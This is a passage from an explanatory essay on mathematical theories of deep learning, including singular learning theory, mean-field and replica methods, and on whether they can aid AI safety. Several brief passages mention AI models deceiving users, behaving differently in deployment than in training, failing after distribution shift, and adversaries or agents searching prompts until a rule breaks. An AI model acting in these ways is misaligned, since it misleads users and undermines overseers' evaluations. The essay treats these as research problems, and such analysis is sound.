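| Replica method | 1975 | 1985 | Capacity | Data are random, with a known distribution |

People used most of these notions loosely before anyone defined them. A definition lets people find out that a common belief is wrong. For example, once "lazy" had an exact meaning, Chizat and colleagues could refute the belief that very wide networks had to be lazy.

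The last column shows why no single tool is enough. Watanabe's theorem and the mean-field limit make opposite assumptions about whether the data or the parameters grow, while developers of language models increase both together. Random matrix theory and the replica method allow both to grow, but usually for data much simpler than text. Kernel theory can use the measured statistics of real images, but only by holding the features fixed.

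A mathematical tool can be useful even when its assumptions don't hold. Vaintrob compares singular learning theory to the harmonic oscillator, which describes some physical systems exactly and gives physicists intuition about many others. The scaling rules of μP also work in networks that are far from infinitely wide. But in such cases the evidence comes from experiments, and the theorem is only a guide to what to try.

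### Did theorists have to wait for the mathematics?

If theorists had been waiting for the mathematics, they would be expected to have used each tool soon after it became available. Only the replica method was used almost that quickly, and even then the question it was used to answer arose after the method was available. Hopfield proposed his network in 1982, and Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky calculated its capacity three years later.

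Hironaka's theorem is the clearest example of the opposite pattern. For two decades after 1964, statisticians had little reason to think they needed it. In 1985 John Hartigan showed that standard likelihood theory fails for mixtures of normal distributions, and in 1993 Katsuyuki Hagiwara and co-workers described the trouble with using a standard statistical criterion to choose the size of a neural network. Watanabe cites both papers, and he applied Hironaka's theorem about six years after the second.

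Dates like these are weak evidence on their own, because we can always find an earlier paper that seems to pose the question once we know the answer. The mean-field limit is better evidence. Several groups derived it independently in 2018, from an equation more than fifty years old. The timing is hard to explain if the obstacle was mathematical. It was more probably because large neural networks had started to work very well, and many people wanted to know why.

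A theory can go unnoticed even after someone has applied it to neural networks. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet told Filan that hardly anyone outside Watanabe's group had closely studied his theory of learning, although neural networks were one of Watanabe's original motivations. When Murfet first opened Watanabe's book, he thought geometry could not be useful for statistics, and put the book away. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel later asked him whether the theory could help with AI alignment. Murfet first said no, but changed his mind after reading more about alignment, and because he had come to expect AI to keep improving as models got larger.

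Deep networks are the main exception. Existing mathematics was often enough for a single neuron or one hidden layer, but progress on deeper networks has depended on new methods. Theorists wanted replica calculations for networks with several hidden layers for decades, and Barbier and colleagues' version appeared only in 2025. Simon and colleagues still list a solvable model of deep, nonlinear learning as an open problem.

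### What theorists had to invent

Deep learning theory borrowed Hironaka's theorem, kernel regression, the Marchenko–Pastur law and the replica trick almost unchanged, but none of them was enough to measure or train a modern network.

In singular learning theory, the missing part was a way to measure $\lambda$ without resolving any singularities. Watanabe found one in 2013, while looking for a cheaper way to calculate the free energy. Let $F(\beta)$ be minus the logarithm of the total posterior weight when we multiply the total loss by an inverse temperature $\beta$. At $\beta=0$ the data have no influence, so $F(0)=0$. The slope of $F$ is the average total loss over the posterior at that temperature. The free energy $F(1)$ must therefore equal the average total loss at some particular $\beta$ between 0 and 1. Watanabe showed that for large $n$ this value is close to

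$$\beta^* = \frac{1}{\log n}.$$

This agrees with the free-energy formula, because at inverse temperature $\beta$ the total loss averages about $\lambda/\beta$ above its minimum, and at $\beta^*$ this is $\lambda\log n$, the penalty in that formula. With 10,000 examples, $\beta^*$ is about 0.11. Sampling at this temperature gives the free energy even when $\lambda$ is unknown, and dividing the excess loss by $\log n$ then gives $\lambda$. In 2023, almost sixty years after Hironaka's theorem, Lau and co-workers added the pull towards the trained weights to obtain an estimator for a single trained network, which researchers could use on a transformer.

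Mean-field theory needed a different addition. Yang and Hu had to derive rules for scaling each layer's starting weights and learning rate, because kinetic theory describes particles in a gas, which have no learning rate and are not arranged in layers. Murfet considers this line of work probably the main success of deep learning theory, "to the extent there are any successes". He says he is not an expert on it, but his opinion carries some weight because he works on a different theory.

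Practical success has not always required new mathematics. The orthogonal starting weights that made networks with 10,000 layers trainable came from existing random matrix theory. The theorists only had to calculate how a signal changes as it passes through an untrained network.

### What an average can and cannot guarantee

All five tools simplify a network by averaging. Mean-field theory replaces individual neurons with their distribution, and random matrix theory replaces individual weights with a spectrum. The replica method averages over datasets, the learning coefficient describes an average over the posterior, and the error formula for kernel regression averages over inputs. Averaging makes the calculations possible because independent fluctuations mostly cancel. Simon and colleagues point out that although researchers can measure anything in a network, the quantities that follow simple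 laws are typically aggregates over many weights and examples.

Safety questions often concern cases that don't show up in an average. Suppose one model has an error of 0.1 on every input, while another has an error of 10 on one input in 10,000 and no error on the rest. Both have an average squared error of 0.01, but only the second makes large mistakes.

The average does limit how common large errors can be. If the average squared error is 0.01, at most 1% of inputs can have an error of 1 or more. A service that answers 100 million requests a day could still make a million such errors daily. To guarantee no more than one a day, the average would have to fall to 0.00000001.

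Even this guarantee covers only inputs from the source we averaged over. Someone who wants a model to misbehave will keep trying new prompts. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts is 63%. An agent that tries many ways to complete a task searches in a similar way, even if nobody wants it to break a rule.

Theorists can partly handle rare cases by averaging over something else. Gardner calculated the volume of a tiny set of weights, and a susceptibility can track the loss on a chosen set of dangerous requests. But someone has to choose those requests, which raises a harder problem about meaning.

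Some networks answer yes-or-no questions with a positive or negative number. Reversing the signs of such a network's last-layer weights reverses every answer. If we also reverse all the training labels, the loss at each new setting of the weights equals the loss at the corresponding old one. With a prior that is symmetric about zero, the free energy and the learning coefficient do not change. Neither do the tangent kernel or the singular values of the weights. All these quantities are therefore the same for a network that gives only true answers and its sign-reversed copy, which gives only false ones.

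A real model that lies about one subject and tells the truth about the rest treats that subject differently, and researchers may be able to measure the difference. But a person, or some trusted source of facts, still has to identify which answers are false.

### The case for a theory

In their April 2026 paper, Simon and colleagues think their theory could help safety by giving regulators clearer concepts and by supporting mechanistic interpretability, though they do not expect it to define honesty. Interpretability researchers rely on several assumptions that nobody has fully justified. One is that each feature a network represents corresponds to a direction in its internal activity. Others are that a feature or circuit occupies only part of the network and matters for only a small fraction of inputs, and that simple mechanisms combine into complex ones. Researchers could use a theory of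 training to derive these assumptions or show when they fail.

Some attention heads in Pythia-1B had overlapping functions. With a theory that predicted when such overlap occurs, an auditor could judge whether it is safe to check components separately. No such theory exists yet, and researchers do not even agree on a formal definition of a feature.

Simon and colleagues also want to explain how mechanisms form during training. They hope such an explanation will do for interpretability what evolution did for biology. They answer critics who think a theory of language models is out of reach by arguing that partial theories already help developers choose training settings and trace a model's behaviour back to its training data.

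*Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) makes a bolder case by comparing AI to the steam engine. Engineers had been improving steam engines by trial and error for decades when a steamboat's boiler exploded at Norwich in 1817, killing ten people. A House of Commons committee then recommended safety valves, pressure tests, and wrought iron instead of cast iron. There were also calls for research into how pressure and temperature affected an engine. Thermodynamics followed decades later, and physicists eventually learned to predict when materials break.

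Hoogland compares more interpretable models to better iron, guardrails to valves, and evaluations of dangerous capabilities to pressure tests. He thinks tests alone will not be enough, because two models can behave identically in training and differently once people use them. He hopes developers will eventually be able to specify the values and abilities they want and work out which training data would produce them, much as physicists have begun to design materials with chosen properties. He acknowledges that his theory describes an idealised Bayesian learner instead of gradient descent, and that its explanation of generalisation relies on the limit of large data.

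By Hoogland's own account, the iron, the valves and the tests came before thermodynamics, and nobody needed the theory to recommend them. Engineers could also measure the pressure in a boiler and knew that too much would burst the metal, whereas AI developers have no equivalent way to measure deception.

Murfet hopes that geometric measurements could show which structures in a model are fragile. He starts from an argument by Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, that a model's abilities may survive a change of circumstances better than its good behaviour does. A model may learn arithmetic very robustly because it explains a vast number of patterns in the world. The behaviour that developers add through fine-tuning explains far fewer patterns, and may be the first thing to fail when the data change. Murfet calls this account a motivating story and says that it has little support so far.

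### The case against

Simon and colleagues themselves give the best statement of the opposing view. They concede that functions with a human meaning "resist mathematical characterization", and invite anyone who doubts this to write a formula that tells dogs from cats using the pixels of an image. People invented deep learning because they could not write such formulas. Honesty is surely harder to define mathematically than a cat, so a theory that needs such a definition cannot study honesty.

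Watanabe's warning about inspecting weights supports this view, since parameters have no fixed roles when many settings give the same function. Watanabe explains that treating those settings as a single point generally fails to solve this problem at singularities.

The single neuron $a\tanh(bx)$ shows why. If $a=0$, the output is zero for every $b$, so all these settings become one point in the new space. Raising $a$ slightly changes the function in the direction of $\tanh(bx)$, which is different for each positive $b$. No finite set of these directions can be combined to produce all the others, so the new space has infinitely many dimensions around this point, and it is no easier to interpret than the original parameters.

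These arguments show that the mathematics cannot supply the meaning of a behaviour. It can still be useful once people supply that meaning through examples. Nobody can write the formula for a cat, but kernel theory can estimate how many labelled pictures a wide, lazy network needs to recognise one. Similarly, Wang and colleagues corrected their reward model using a benchmark that contained examples, without defining a good answer.

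Developers have no such examples for a kind of deception that no model has yet shown. Hoogland suggests that adding higher-order terms to the susceptibility calculation may let researchers predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and notes that physicists rarely need to go far beyond the second order. That could work if the model changes gradually. But the expansion starts from the model's currently dominant solutions, and in a large system researchers can't use it to foresee a first-order transition to a separate set of solutions.
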